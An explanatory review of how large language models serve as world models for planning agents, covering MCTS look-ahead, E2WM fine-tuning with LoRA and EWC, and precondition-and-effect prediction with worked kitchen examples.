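# Using large language models directly as world models: fine-tuning, prompting and the human work they need

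## What it means to use a language model as a world model

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Robots, game-playing programs and industrial controllers use world models to predict the result of an action before taking it, which matters when a wrong move breaks something or wastes an hour. Engineers have usually built these models by either writing the environment's rules by hand or training a neural network on records of what had happened in it. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word.

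A language model might serve as a world model because people constantly write about causes and effects, and the model is trained on that text. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) argues that language models inherit much of this knowledge, including that water pours out of a bottle when someone pushes it. The same paper shows GPT-4 failing at simple tasks, including one about rearranging blocks. A typical answer to such a problem lists moves without tracking where the blocks are after each one, so it includes impossible moves. The model may have the relevant knowledge, but getting usable predictions from it still takes human work, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot.

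### States, actions, rewards and beliefs

Suppose someone asks a household robot for some fruit, an example from *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023). The robot is standing empty-handed in front of a closed fridge with an apple inside. That sentence is a rough *state*, a description of everything in the environment that matters for what happens next. It leaves out the fridge's colour because that doesn't affect what happens. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as opening the fridge, taking the apple or walking to the dining table. A *transition* is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. For example, the robot starts in front of the closed fridge and opens it, and in the next state the fridge is open and everything else is the same.

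A world model is p(s'|s,a), the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If a fridge door jams one time in twenty when the agent tries to open it, the open-door state gets probability 0.95 and the unchanged state gets 0.05. Some language-model methods predict only one next state, without probabilities. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an agent for Minecraft and household tasks, defines the model as a function that takes s and a and returns an estimate of s'.

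A *reward* is a number that measures the robot's success. It might be 1 when the apple reaches the person who asked for it and 0 otherwise, perhaps minus 0.01 for every action to discourage unnecessary ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the agent's aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given a state or a history, such as "if the fridge is closed and the hand is empty, open the fridge."

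One language model can serve as both a policy and a world model, so the two roles are easy to confuse. It acts as a policy when it is asked how to get some fruit and lists steps, such as going to the kitchen and opening the fridge. It acts as a world model when it predicts where a robot would be and what it would see after going to the kitchen. Zhao and colleagues draw this distinction, and they count SayCan and Voyager among the agents that use a language model as a policy.

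So far we have assumed that the robot knows the apple's location, which is part of the state. A real robot cannot see through a fridge door, so it needs a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over possible states. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the apple is in the fridge, 0.3 that it is on the dining table and 0.1 that it is in the cupboard. It opens the fridge and finds no apple. Bayes' rule sets the fridge's probability to 0 and rescales the others to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 for the table and 0.25 for the cupboard. Murphy calls computing exact beliefs and the best policy based on them "wildly intractable", and practical planners use approximations.

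State descriptions in the experiments look much like this one, only longer. One sample from Zhou and colleagues, set in a simulated kitchen, lists 23 places the agent can reach, a fridge containing a lettuce, a mug and a potato, an empty microwave, a cup in the agent's hand, and the agent's position at the microwave. The simulator outputs a running dialogue in ordinary English, and the team wrote scripts to convert it into these descriptions. Writing the scripts is a small amount of human work, but it is easy to overlook when estimating how much work a method needs.

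### Four jobs under one name

The term "world model" covers at least four different jobs, and a language model that does one well may not do the others well.

One use of a language model is to guess the hidden starting state. Before the robot can plan, it needs some idea of where the apple is. Text is a decent source, since people write about fruit in fridges and bowls far more than about fruit in washing machines. In LLM-MCTS, an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, the language model supplies this kind of commonsense prior belief. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, reports that the algorithm gets this belief by repeatedly sampling GPT-3.5 for the locations of objects. Strictly speaking, the model isn't predicting a transition here, because nothing has happened yet.

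Another job is to predict whether an action is possible. The robot can take the apple only if its hand is free and the fridge is open. Such requirements are the action's *preconditions*, and its *effects* are what it makes true or false. Zhou and colleagues have their model predict success or failure first and then the details of the new state, because they consider it hard to predict the whole state at once in a complex environment. Anyone can also mark a yes-or-no prediction right or wrong. Free-text descriptions of a state are harder to grade because, as Li and colleagues point out, there is rarely a single correct wording of what comes next.

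In the strict definition, a world model predicts the next state. After the robot takes the apple from the fridge, the apple is in its hand, no longer in the fridge, and the fridge door is still open. A model can easily omit the open door from its description because the action didn't change it. The model can produce the full next state or only the change. Li and colleagues find that full descriptions work well for compact environments, while changes work better for web pages, where one click alters a few items out of thousands of words. Small error rates matter because planners chain predictions together. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the steps in a ten-step chain are right only about 60% of the time.

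The last job is to score the result by supplying the reward. Often the environment already does this, and the planner only needs to check whether the person got the apple. Sometimes the language model has to rate how promising a half-finished plan looks. Definitions differ on whether scoring is part of the world model. The broad survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the reward function alongside the transitions, while the definition p(s'|s,a) covers only the transitions.

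These distinctions matter because most of the experiments report how often an agent completes its task, which does not by itself show whether the language model can predict what an action does. A robot could fetch the apple every time because the language model correctly guessed that it was in the fridge, while a conventional simulator worked out every transition.

### Predicting directly or writing a model down

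*Direct use* means that the language model itself makes the predictions. The alternative is to have it write a program or a formal description, which then makes the predictions. The WorldCoder agent (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) builds its world model as code and revises the code as it interacts with the environment. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write descriptions in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, corrects them with feedback in plain English and passes them to a separate planning program.

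In a PDDL-style description, opening the fridge is an entry with two preconditions (the robot is at the fridge, the fridge is closed) and one effect (the fridge is open). The planner can reuse that entry as often as needed without calling the language model again, whereas a planner that uses the language model directly as its world model has to call it for every prediction.

That difference makes written models much faster to run, which is Murphy's main reason for favouring them. With direct use, a planner that looks five steps ahead along twenty candidate sequences makes a hundred calls to the language model before the robot acts. Murphy also remarks that treating a pre-trained language model as p(s'|s,a) "rarely works out of the box", though suitable training can make it work. Zhou and colleagues instead credit direct use with better adaptability and computational efficiency, since it needs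 no model-building phase. Both can be right about efficiency. Direct use avoids the work of building a model but takes more computation for each prediction, so which approach is more efficient depends on how many predictions the agent will need.

Besides speed, the choice between code and a language model depends on the environment. Code suits environments whose rules are fixed and can be written down, such as games or software tools, but Li and colleagues see no substitute for a language model where the outcome depends on open-ended everyday knowledge. Written models can also require the agent to know a lot at the start. The system of Guan and colleagues did clearly better than existing methods on two standard planning domains and a household-robot domain, but it assumes that the agent can see the whole state, so their robot would have to look inside every cupboard before it began to plan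 for the apple.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights of an already trained model further. For a world model, the natural training examples are transitions. In the fridge example, the input describes the closed fridge and the action of opening it, and the target describes the open fridge. Training changes the weights so that the target becomes more probable. The usual measure of error is the average of −ln p(s'|s,a) over the recorded transitions. The error on a single transition is 0.69 if the model gave the true next state a probability of 0.5, and 0.05 if it gave a probability of 0.95. Someone first has to obtain the transitions from a real environment, a simulator or another language model that makes them up.

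*Prompting* steers a model with instructions and examples in its input and leaves the weights unchanged. A prompt for the kitchen might state what the robot can do, give two or three worked transitions, and end with the present state and the proposed action, so that the model's continuation is the prediction. This works because large language models can pick up a pattern from a handful of examples. Each new call needs the whole prompt again. Li and colleagues stress that rewording the prompt will not help if the model never learned how an environment behaves. A person or another system then has to find the missing facts and add them to the prompt.

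Whether fine-tuning or prompting takes less work depends on what changes. If a family fits a child lock to the fridge, a fine-tuned model needs new transitions in which the door stays shut, and then more training. A prompted model needs one extra sentence, but somebody has to notice the lock and think to write it. A method's *labour cost* is the human working time spent on making it work, excluding the computing bill. Its *flexibility* is how little must be redone when the environment, its rules or the task changes.

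### Looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search

A single prediction is of limited use, so a planner chains predictions into *rollouts*, which are simulated sequences of actions and predicted states, and compares their final states. In look-ahead planning, the agent simulates several rollouts, takes the first action of the best one, observes the actual result, and plans again from there.

Trying every possible future is impractical even in a kitchen. With ten actions to choose from at each of six steps, there are a million sequences, and even more futures if actions can fail, as when a door jams. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is a planning method that grows a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on branches that look good or have been explored little. It became famous through AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a champion-level human player in 2016. Each node in the tree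 is a state and each branch is an action, and the search repeats four phases.

The first phase, selection, starts at the current state and moves down the tree, at each node picking the action with the best combination of good past results and few past tries. When the path reaches a state–action pair with no node below it, expansion uses the world model to predict the next state and adds that state to the tree. Simulation then evaluates the new state, either by rolling forward with a simple policy or by estimating its value directly. Finally, backup uses the result to update the average for every action along the path. After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

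The balance in the selection phase usually comes from a formula called UCT. At state s the search picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + w·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the average result of action a so far, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries of all actions at s, and w sets how much curiosity counts. Each action gets one try before the formula applies.

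Suppose the robot is in the hall and the search has run eight rounds from there. Action A, going to the fridge, has an average of 0.6 over six visits. Action B, going to the dining table, has an average of 0.4 over two. With w = 1, A scores 0.6 + √(ln 8 / 6), about 1.19, and B scores 0.4 + √(ln 8 / 2), about 1.42. The search tries the dining table next, despite its lower average, because it has been tried only twice. If the robot finds nothing there and the try returns 0, B's average falls to 0.27 over three visits and its score to about 1.12. A's score rises slightly to 1.21 because the hall now has nine visits, so the search goes back to the fridge.

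In this loop, a language model can supply the next state during expansion. It can also supply a policy, as a prior probability P(s,a) that an action is worth trying. A common variant of the formula replaces the curiosity term with w·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). If the fridge has a prior of 0.8 and the table 0.2, the original counts yield about 0.92 for the fridge and 0.59 for the table, so the search never makes the detour. When the true state is hidden, each round can begin by drawing one possible state from the belief, so the apple is in the fridge in most rounds and on the table in some.

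None of this repairs a bad world model. In chess or Go, the rules determine exactly what each move leads to, but Hu and Shu note that real problems offer no such certainty. If a language model wrongly predicts that the robot can take the apple through a closed door, the search will find that shortcut, score it highly, and return to it more times as the number of rounds grows.

### Where researchers test these methods

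Four environments come up repeatedly. VirtualHome is a 3D simulated household with hundreds of objects and containers. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an environment where the agent sees only part of the state and needs many actions to finish a task. ALFWorld is a text-based household simulator with six types of task, such as putting a cooled lettuce on a countertop. Blocksworld is a puzzle about moving blocks into a target arrangement. Minecraft is an open-ended video game in which a player gathers materials and crafts tools, moving up from wood to diamond and redstone. An attempt to mine something with the wrong tool fails.

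All four run on programmed rules, so researchers can check a prediction against the truth. But a model that succeeds in them has only succeeded in a simplified world, with whatever complications the programmers included. A fridge in ALFWorld, for example, has a child lock only if a programmer added one.

### Two ways of sorting the same methods

Five methods that use language models directly as world models have become standard points of comparison. They are usually grouped as in an appendix to the WALL-E paper, where Zhou and colleagues divide them into fine-tuning and prompting. The fine-tuning methods are those of Xiang and colleagues, who trained language models on experience from a simulated home, and Xie and colleagues, who trained them on the preconditions and effects of actions. The prompting methods are LLM-MCTS; Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which prompts one model to propose steps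 and predict their results; and RAFA, which has the model plan future trajectories and predict their states as it gathers feedback. Zhou and colleagues call such approaches "labor-intensive and inflexible", a criticism that motivates their own method.

Ding and colleagues divide the field differently. Their survey separates systems in which the language model's output is the action from systems that use a language model as one module beside a planner or a checking program. It puts Xiang and colleagues' work and RAFA in the modular group with Guan and colleagues' PDDL system, which WALL-E places in a separate category. In discussing Xiang and colleagues' work, the survey also applies the term "world model" to the VirtualHome simulator that supplies the language model with knowledge, rather than to the language model itself. The newer survey by Li and colleagues agrees with WALL-E on the main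 division. It separates learned from prompted models and keeps both apart from code, with Xie and colleagues' work among the learned models and LLM-MCTS and RAP among the prompted ones.

The split between fine-tuning and prompting is more useful for a question about human labour, because collecting training data and writing prompts are different kinds of work that people do at different times. But it groups methods by how researchers prepare the language model and ignores what the model is then used for. It puts LLM-MCTS and RAP in the same group, although LLM-MCTS uses its language model to guess where things are and RAP uses its model to predict what happens next.

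## Fine-tuning on experience gathered in a simulated home

The earlier of the two fine-tuning methods is E2WM (Embodied Experiences from World Models). In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) observed that even ChatGPT made mistakes when counting the objects in a place. They attributed these mistakes to a lack of embodied experience, meaning experience of moving around, handling things and seeing what happens. To provide this experience, they ran characters in the VirtualHome simulator, turned the records into text and fine-tuned language models on that text.

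### Collecting the experience

VirtualHome represents a home as objects and the relations between them, such as an apple on a table. It accepts 36 kinds of action, from opening and grabbing to scrubbing and sleeping. A template turns each action into English, so the record of a simulation is a sequence of English sentences.

Part of the data comes from a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search to find actions that achieve a goal. Xiang and colleagues took household activities and their goals from RobotHow, a knowledge base of housework. Each goal is a list of conditions. For setting the table, the fork and the plate must both be on the table. The planner receives +2 for each condition it meets and loses 0.1 at every step. A condition is removed from the list once met, so lifting the fork and putting it back earns no second reward. A plan that places both items in six steps scores 2 × 2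 − 6 × 0.1 = 3.4, and one that also opens and closes the fridge scores 3.2. VirtualHome computes the result of every action in this search, which does not involve the language model.

The rest of the data comes from characters who wander and act at random, sometimes with several handling the same objects at once. The system records the path and final location of every object, including any that a character has carried out of sight.

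The team made four training tasks from these records. In plan generation, the model reads the name of an activity and a few relevant facts, such as that the sofa and TV are in the living room, and writes the steps. In activity recognition, the model reads the steps and names the activity. Both tasks use the planner's output.

The other two tasks come from the random wandering. In a counting story, Tom might put an apple on the bookshelf, scrub a plate in the kitchen and then put the plate on the bookshelf. The model has to answer that the bookshelf holds two items, an apple and a plate. In object path tracking, Tom picks up a plate in the kitchen and carries it to the living room, where Mary takes it and goes to the bedroom. The plate's correct path is kitchen, living room, bedroom.

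Training lowers a loss, L_V. For each word y_m of a correct answer, the loss adds −ln P(y_m | y_<m, x), where x is the question and y_<m is the part of the answer before that word. Activity recognition has a weight of 0.7 in the total, and the other tasks each have a weight of 1.

### Forgetting, and two ways to limit it

Training a language model only on household stories can damage its other knowledge. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes *catastrophic forgetting* as the abrupt loss of an old task's knowledge when a network learns a new one. Both tasks use the same weights, and training changes them to suit the new task. A model could lose its ability to write a letter while learning where plates go, because training on household data doesn't penalise that loss.

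Xiang and colleagues combined two existing remedies. One was *low-rank adaptation*, or *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. A language model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a frozen matrix W* with W* + BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. The E2WM experiments used a *rank* of 8, which means that B had 8 columns and A had 8 rows. For a W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training would adjust 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. LoRA was originally designed to make fine-tuning less expensive. On GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

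A and B are small, but their product can change every entry of the big matrix, so an adapter can still harm the model. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained adapters less than 0.5% the size of the model and saw severe losses of general ability, even with small datasets and few training steps.

The other remedy, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to the old task. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. In combination with LoRA, the quantity to minimise becomes

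L(θ) = L_V(θ) + λ Σ F_ii h_i²

θ stands for the model's weights and L_V is the household loss. The change in weight i is h_i, the matching entry of BA. F_ii, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how important weight i is for the original training text. It is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, squared for each passage in a sample of the text and then averaged. The sum Σ runs over all the adapted weights, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the household loss.

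The team used λ = 2 for a model with 6 billion weights. At that value, changing a weight with F_ii = 4 by 0.1 adds a penalty of 2 × 4 × 0.1² = 0.08, while the same change to a weight with F_ii = 0.01 adds only 0.0002. Training therefore makes larger changes to the weights that matter little for ordinary text.

### What the tuned models could do

Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: GPT-Neo-1.3B, GPT-J-6B, OPT-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fine-tuning on a single consumer graphics card took 40 minutes for GPT-Neo and 220 minutes for GPT-J. They tested the models on 11 household tasks they built and eight tasks from bAbI, a collection of short reasoning puzzles in story form. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 64.28% across 18 tasks, although its results tables list 19.

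That average is a relative gain, and the gains vary widely by task. GPT-J's path-tracking score, which measures how closely its list of rooms matches the true one, almost tripled from 33.86 to 98.67 out of 100. Its counting accuracy rose from 30.41% to 67.01%. Its activity recognition score started at 87.98% and rose by about half a point.

The main measure for plans was Rouge-L, which scores overlap with a plan that a person wrote. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score from 34.31 to 51.23, and by almost as much on activities missing from its training. Because a good plan can score poorly by using different words, the team also asked three people to judge whether GPT-J's plans for 150 sampled tasks would accomplish them. The share judged successful rose from 24.0% to 62.4%.

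The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 66.49% on counting and 59.53 on path tracking, so the tuned GPT-J matched or beat a much larger model on these two tasks. All these models are now long out of date, and the scores are useful mainly for showing the effect of tuning. Tuning lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 43.21% to 30.25% on a test of identifying which object is irrelevant to a chore, while ChatGPT scored 87.65%. The test uses irrelevant objects because a model can pass the ordinary version just by associating words that often occur together.

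To check for forgetting, the team measured *perplexity* on 5,000 samples from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A value of 3.4 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity only from 3.443 to 3.537. This is a lenient test of EWC because its penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter for such text, but GPT-J's scores also stayed about the same on SuperGLUE, a set of general language tests.

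### What each part contributed

Xiang and colleagues compared several ways to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The scores below are Rouge-L for plans, accuracy for activities and counting, and path overlap for tracking. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model and method | Plans | Activities | Counting | Tracking | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, untuned | 34.31 | 87.98 | 30.41 | 33.86 | 3.443 |
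| GPT-J, LoRA | 51.23 | 90.16 | 63.92 | 97.22 | 3.675 |
| GPT-J, LoRA and EWC | 51.23 | 88.52 | 67.01 | 98.67 | 3.537 |
| GPT-Neo, untuned | 21.25 | 69.22 | 22.68 | 30.80 | 4.120 |
| GPT-Neo, EWC | 48.56 | 89.98 | 55.67 | 95.96 | 4.995 |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA | 51.24 | 87.98 | 27.84 | 87.28 | 4.360 |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA and KL penalty | 45.99 | 81.42 | 49.48 | 63.59 | 5.029 |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA and EWC | 49.70 | 85.43 | 28.87 | 85.91 | 4.193 |

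LoRA alone gives GPT-J nearly all its gains. Adding EWC leaves planning performance unchanged, slightly lowers performance on activities, and gets six more of the 194 counting questions right. EWC mainly protects general language ability, reducing the rise in perplexity from 0.232 to 0.094.

Both limits also reduce how much the model learns, most clearly in GPT-Neo's counting. With EWC alone, which lets training adjust every weight, GPT-Neo scored 55.67%, about twice its score with LoRA, but perplexity rose by a fifth. Later studies found the same trade-off. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, learned several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% when training adjusted all the weights and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was five points lower. *LoRA Learns Less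 and Forgets Less* (2024) also reports that LoRA's rank controls how much a model forgets.

The KL penalty in the table discourages the tuned model's word probabilities from drifting away from the original model's. It did badly here, possibly because of how the team applied it. Riemer and colleagues show that for small changes a KL penalty is approximately a Fisher-weighted one, so it should behave much like EWC. In their own experiments, combining a KL penalty with some ordinary web text in the training data almost eliminated forgetting.

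E2WM's use of EWC also limits flexibility, because the team computed F only once, from the original training text. If the model later has to learn a second home, F contains nothing about the first. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed F of this kind on an image classifier that learned a series of tasks. The classifier's final accuracy was 83.87%, only slightly above the 82.99% it reached without a penalty. The paper's own method, which updates F after every task, reached 87.91%.

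Xiang and colleagues also retrained GPT-Neo, leaving out one of the four household tasks each time. When they left out path tracking, the model scored 29.90 on that task, slightly below the untuned model. Training on planning and counting did not measurably improve its ability to track an object, such as a plate, from room to room.

GPT-Neo answered fewer counting questions correctly after training on the counting task (28.87%) than without that training (35.05%). The team suggests that the model may pick up counting from the other tasks. But the difference is 12 answers out of 194, which could well be chance, and GPT-Neo with an adapter had barely learned to count.

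### Learning from a simpler simulator

In E2WM, people decided which exercises to make from the simulator's records. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models*, Liu and Zhao (2024) object that this does not scale, and add that collecting experience in a faithful environment can be expensive or, in driving, dangerous. Their method, GLIMO, gathers experience in a deliberately simplified simulator and has a language-model agent write the questions.

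The agent acts in the simplified environment, checks whether it reached its goal and compares the attempt with similar earlier ones. It then writes new questions and answers, starting from a small set of examples, and filters out those that add little. Some questions are about the reasons behind a decision, and others are about what would have happened under different circumstances. Liu and Zhao fine-tune open models on the results, again with LoRA.

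They tested the method on city driving and on a puzzle game in which a warrior fights through a tower. The game's training version has a single map, one type of monster and one type of key. The full version adds shops, keys in three colours and a vampire that drains part of the warrior's life each turn. The driving task's training version has highways and steady traffic, and the full version adds cyclists, congestion and drivers who swerve or stop without warning.

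The tuned LLaMA-3 models completed more of the full-version tasks than GPT-4 did. Liu and Zhao then raised success rates by replacing part of the simple data with the same amount of data from the full version, but the benefit shrank quickly once a quarter of the data came from the full version. This is encouraging for flexibility, because a rough simulator is easier to build than an exact one. The tuned model completed 78.45% of the game tasks when GPT-4 wrote the questions, compared with 51.2% when the smaller LLaMA-3 8B wrote them. Both versions of each environment are simulations, so the experiments don't show whether a rough simulator can prepare a model for a real street.

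### Is the tuned model a world model?

Despite how Zhou and colleagues classify E2WM, the E2WM paper itself uses the term "world model" for VirtualHome. Liu and Zhao likewise call their simulators world models. Later in 2023, Hu and Shu, who co-wrote the E2WM paper, classed Reasoning via Planning under language models that act as world models, and E2WM under ways of enriching a language model with experience. The NeurIPS tutorial *Language Models Meet World Models*, which shares the E2WM paper's title, is closer to Zhou and colleagues' view. According to its abstract, it would show how language models can "learn world models from embodied experiences".

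Path tracking is the best reason to call the tuned GPT-J a world model. To list the rooms where a plate has been, a model must apply the effect of each action in turn. When Tom walks to the living room, for example, the plate moves only if he is holding it. Tracking the plate therefore means predicting transitions for one part of the state, which GPT-J does almost perfectly. Some of the skill also carried over to stories outside VirtualHome. On bAbI questions that ask for a list, such as everything a person is holding, its accuracy rose from 34.74% to 84.99%.

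Other results suggest that the models learned something narrower. GPT-J got 34.50% of questions right about where an object had been just before or after a certain room, up from 30.00% before tuning, even though the answer is part of the path it can recite. Its accuracy fell from 40.48% to 26.08% on bAbI puzzles that combine two facts, such as who has the football and where that person is. A model with a general grasp of where things are should manage both tasks. LLaMA reached 79.00% on the questions about rooms, but OPT, which is the same size, dropped from 37.00% to 33.00%.

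Recent surveys set a higher standard for world models than tracking. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, reserve the term "world model" for systems that can answer questions about what an intervention would do. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes three ascending levels: consistent prediction of whatever matters for the task, correct responses when the action changes, and a measurable improvement in decisions. Path tracking is partial evidence for the first level. Evidence for the second would require pairs of stories that differ in a single action, such as Mary grabbing the plate in one and only touching it in the other. For the third, a planner would have to make better choices by using the language model's predictions.

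E2WM has no such planner. VirtualHome makes the predictions during the search, and the tuned language model writes out its plans directly, as a policy. So E2WM shows that fine-tuning can, with modest resources, teach a language model to track objects, which is one component of a world model, but it never tests the model as a world model. The simulator's records could have supplied real transitions, and other researchers later trained models on recorded interactions in that form. Xiang and Hu later worked on *PAN* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model that does the simulating itself. Every action in the E2WM paper's example stories succeeds, and training only on successful actions, whether as stories or as recorded transitions, gives a model no practice in predicting when an action will fail.

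## Fine-tuning on what actions require and what they change

In *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied what makes an action fail, a question E2WM does not address. They fine-tuned one small language model to list an action's preconditions and another to list its effects, and used GPT-4 to compare both lists with the current state. Together, the three models predict whether an action is possible and what state follows it, which makes them a world model in the strict sense. They tested the method on cooking, where most steps depend on earlier ones.

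### Preconditions and effects before language models

Planning researchers have described actions in this way for more than fifty years. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented a planning program for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. The program represents a state as a collection of logical statements. (Nilsson and Fikes called this collection a "world model", but it would now be called a state.) Every action has preconditions, an *add list* of statements that it makes true, and a *delete list* of statements that may stop being true. When the robot goes from the door to the window, the program deletes "the robot is at the door" and adds "the robot is at the window".

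The two lists deal with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Green needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and sometimes had to prove after a move that a particular box was still in place. STRIPS assumes that anything absent from the lists stays the same.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, write the modern form of the update as

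s' = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

for any action a whose preconditions are all in s. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes the members of the second set from the first.

Someone has to write these lists for every action, in the same fixed vocabulary as the state, because a program that looks for exact matches won't recognise that a heated skillet is a hot pan. Xie and colleagues instead use fine-tuned models to write the lists and GPT-4 to match them with the state.

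### From an action to the next state

Both small models are versions of FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. The team trained them on a single graphics card. Each takes an action in plain English as input, but not the state, and outputs its list in plain English.

GPT-4 then does two jobs. It first looks in the state for an item with the same meaning as each precondition, and the system refuses the action if any precondition has no match. If the action is allowed, GPT-4 finds the items in the state that contradict the effects. The system removes those items and adds the effects:

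s' = (s \ {x ∈ s : x contradicts eff(a)}) ∪ eff(a)

Suppose a cook is starting an omelette and the state contains four facts: the eggs are in their shells, the bowl is empty, the pan is on the stove, and the pan is cold. The cook then tries three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Outcome | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack the eggs into the bowl | The eggs are in their shells; the bowl is empty | Allowed | The eggs are in their shells; the bowl is empty | The cracked eggs are in the bowl |
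| Pour the eggs into the pan | The cracked eggs are in the bowl; the pan is hot | Refused | Nothing | Nothing |
| Heat the pan | The pan is on the stove | Allowed | The pan is cold | The pan is hot |

The state now contains three facts: the cracked eggs are in the bowl, the pan is on the stove, and the pan is hot. If the cook tries again to pour the eggs, the system will allow it. The pan's position has stayed in the state because nothing contradicted it, as in STRIPS.

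Unlike STRIPS, this method has no delete list and relies on contradictions to find what has stopped being true. This can fail when the cook uses up part of something. Suppose the state records that the carton holds four eggs, and the cook cracks two of them into a bowl. The effect "two cracked eggs are in the bowl" doesn't contradict "the carton holds four eggs", so unless the effect model also predicts the change to the carton, the updated state will include six eggs instead of four.

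*Reasoning about action. I* (Ginsberg and Smith, 1988) proposed a similar idea, updating a description to the nearest possible world where the action's consequences hold. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) showed that this approach does not solve the frame problem, apparently because it does not distinguish the state of the world from a description of that state. The egg example has the same weakness. If the state had been described as "all four eggs are in the carton", there would have been a contradiction for GPT-4 to find.

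*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) links language models' errors to the frame problem and two other old problems in reasoning about actions. The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. Heating a pan melts any butter in it, but the effect model of Xie and colleagues has no information about whether the pan contains butter, so it lists the same effects either way. The *qualification problem* is that an action usually depends on more conditions than anyone can list. If the precondition model leaves out the stove's gas supply, the system may allow an impossible action. If it includes the gas supply but the state doesn't mention it, the system will reject the action even when it is possible, because it treats a missing fact as false.

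The method combines fine-tuning with prompting, although Zhou and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models list what each action requires and changes, and a prompted GPT-4 matches those lists to the current state. The lists depend only on the action, so a planner could store and reuse them, but it would have to call GPT-4 again for every new state. If a new stove had a child lock, someone would have to retrain the precondition model or correct its list, while the matching prompts could stay the same.

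### Writing a corpus of linked steps

Xie and colleagues knew of no existing collection of actions, preconditions and effects in which the steps depended strongly on one another. They expected human annotation to be costly, so they had GPT-4 write the examples, using a procedure they call *global-local* prompting:

1. GPT-4 writes a plan whose steps depend on one another.
2. It drops steps that have little connection to the rest, and can add new ones to keep the plan coherent.
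3. It writes preconditions and effects for each step.
4. It identifies steps whose preconditions and effects are poorly linked to those of other steps, rewrites them once, and drops steps that are still poorly linked.
5. It lists the preconditions and effects that have no counterpart elsewhere in the plan. The team then removes the 5% of plans with the highest share of these.

The second and fourth steps check individual actions (the "local" part), and the last step compares whole plans. The team ran the procedure thousands of times and kept more than 2,000 plans averaging about 20 actions each, or roughly 40,000 actions in total.

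The links matter because a planner builds its plan from them. To cook the eggs, it can work backward from needing a hot pan to the action of heating one. If the effect model predicted only "the kitchen is warmer" for heating a pan, the prediction would be correct but useless to this planner.

People who inspected 30 of the finished plans found that 87% had well-linked steps. They also compared 30 pairs, each with one rejected plan and one kept plan, and found fewer links in the rejected plan 80% of the time. People agreed with GPT-4 on only 73% of 30 steps it had dropped as unconnected, so the procedure also threw away some good material.

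Selecting for links between steps may also have distorted the corpus. In the fourth step, GPT-4 is instructed to make preconditions and effects both accurate and more dependent on those of other steps, and these goals can conflict. For example, a cook can chop parsley at almost any time. If the corpus drops such steps or invents links for them, it makes cooking look more rigidly ordered than it is.

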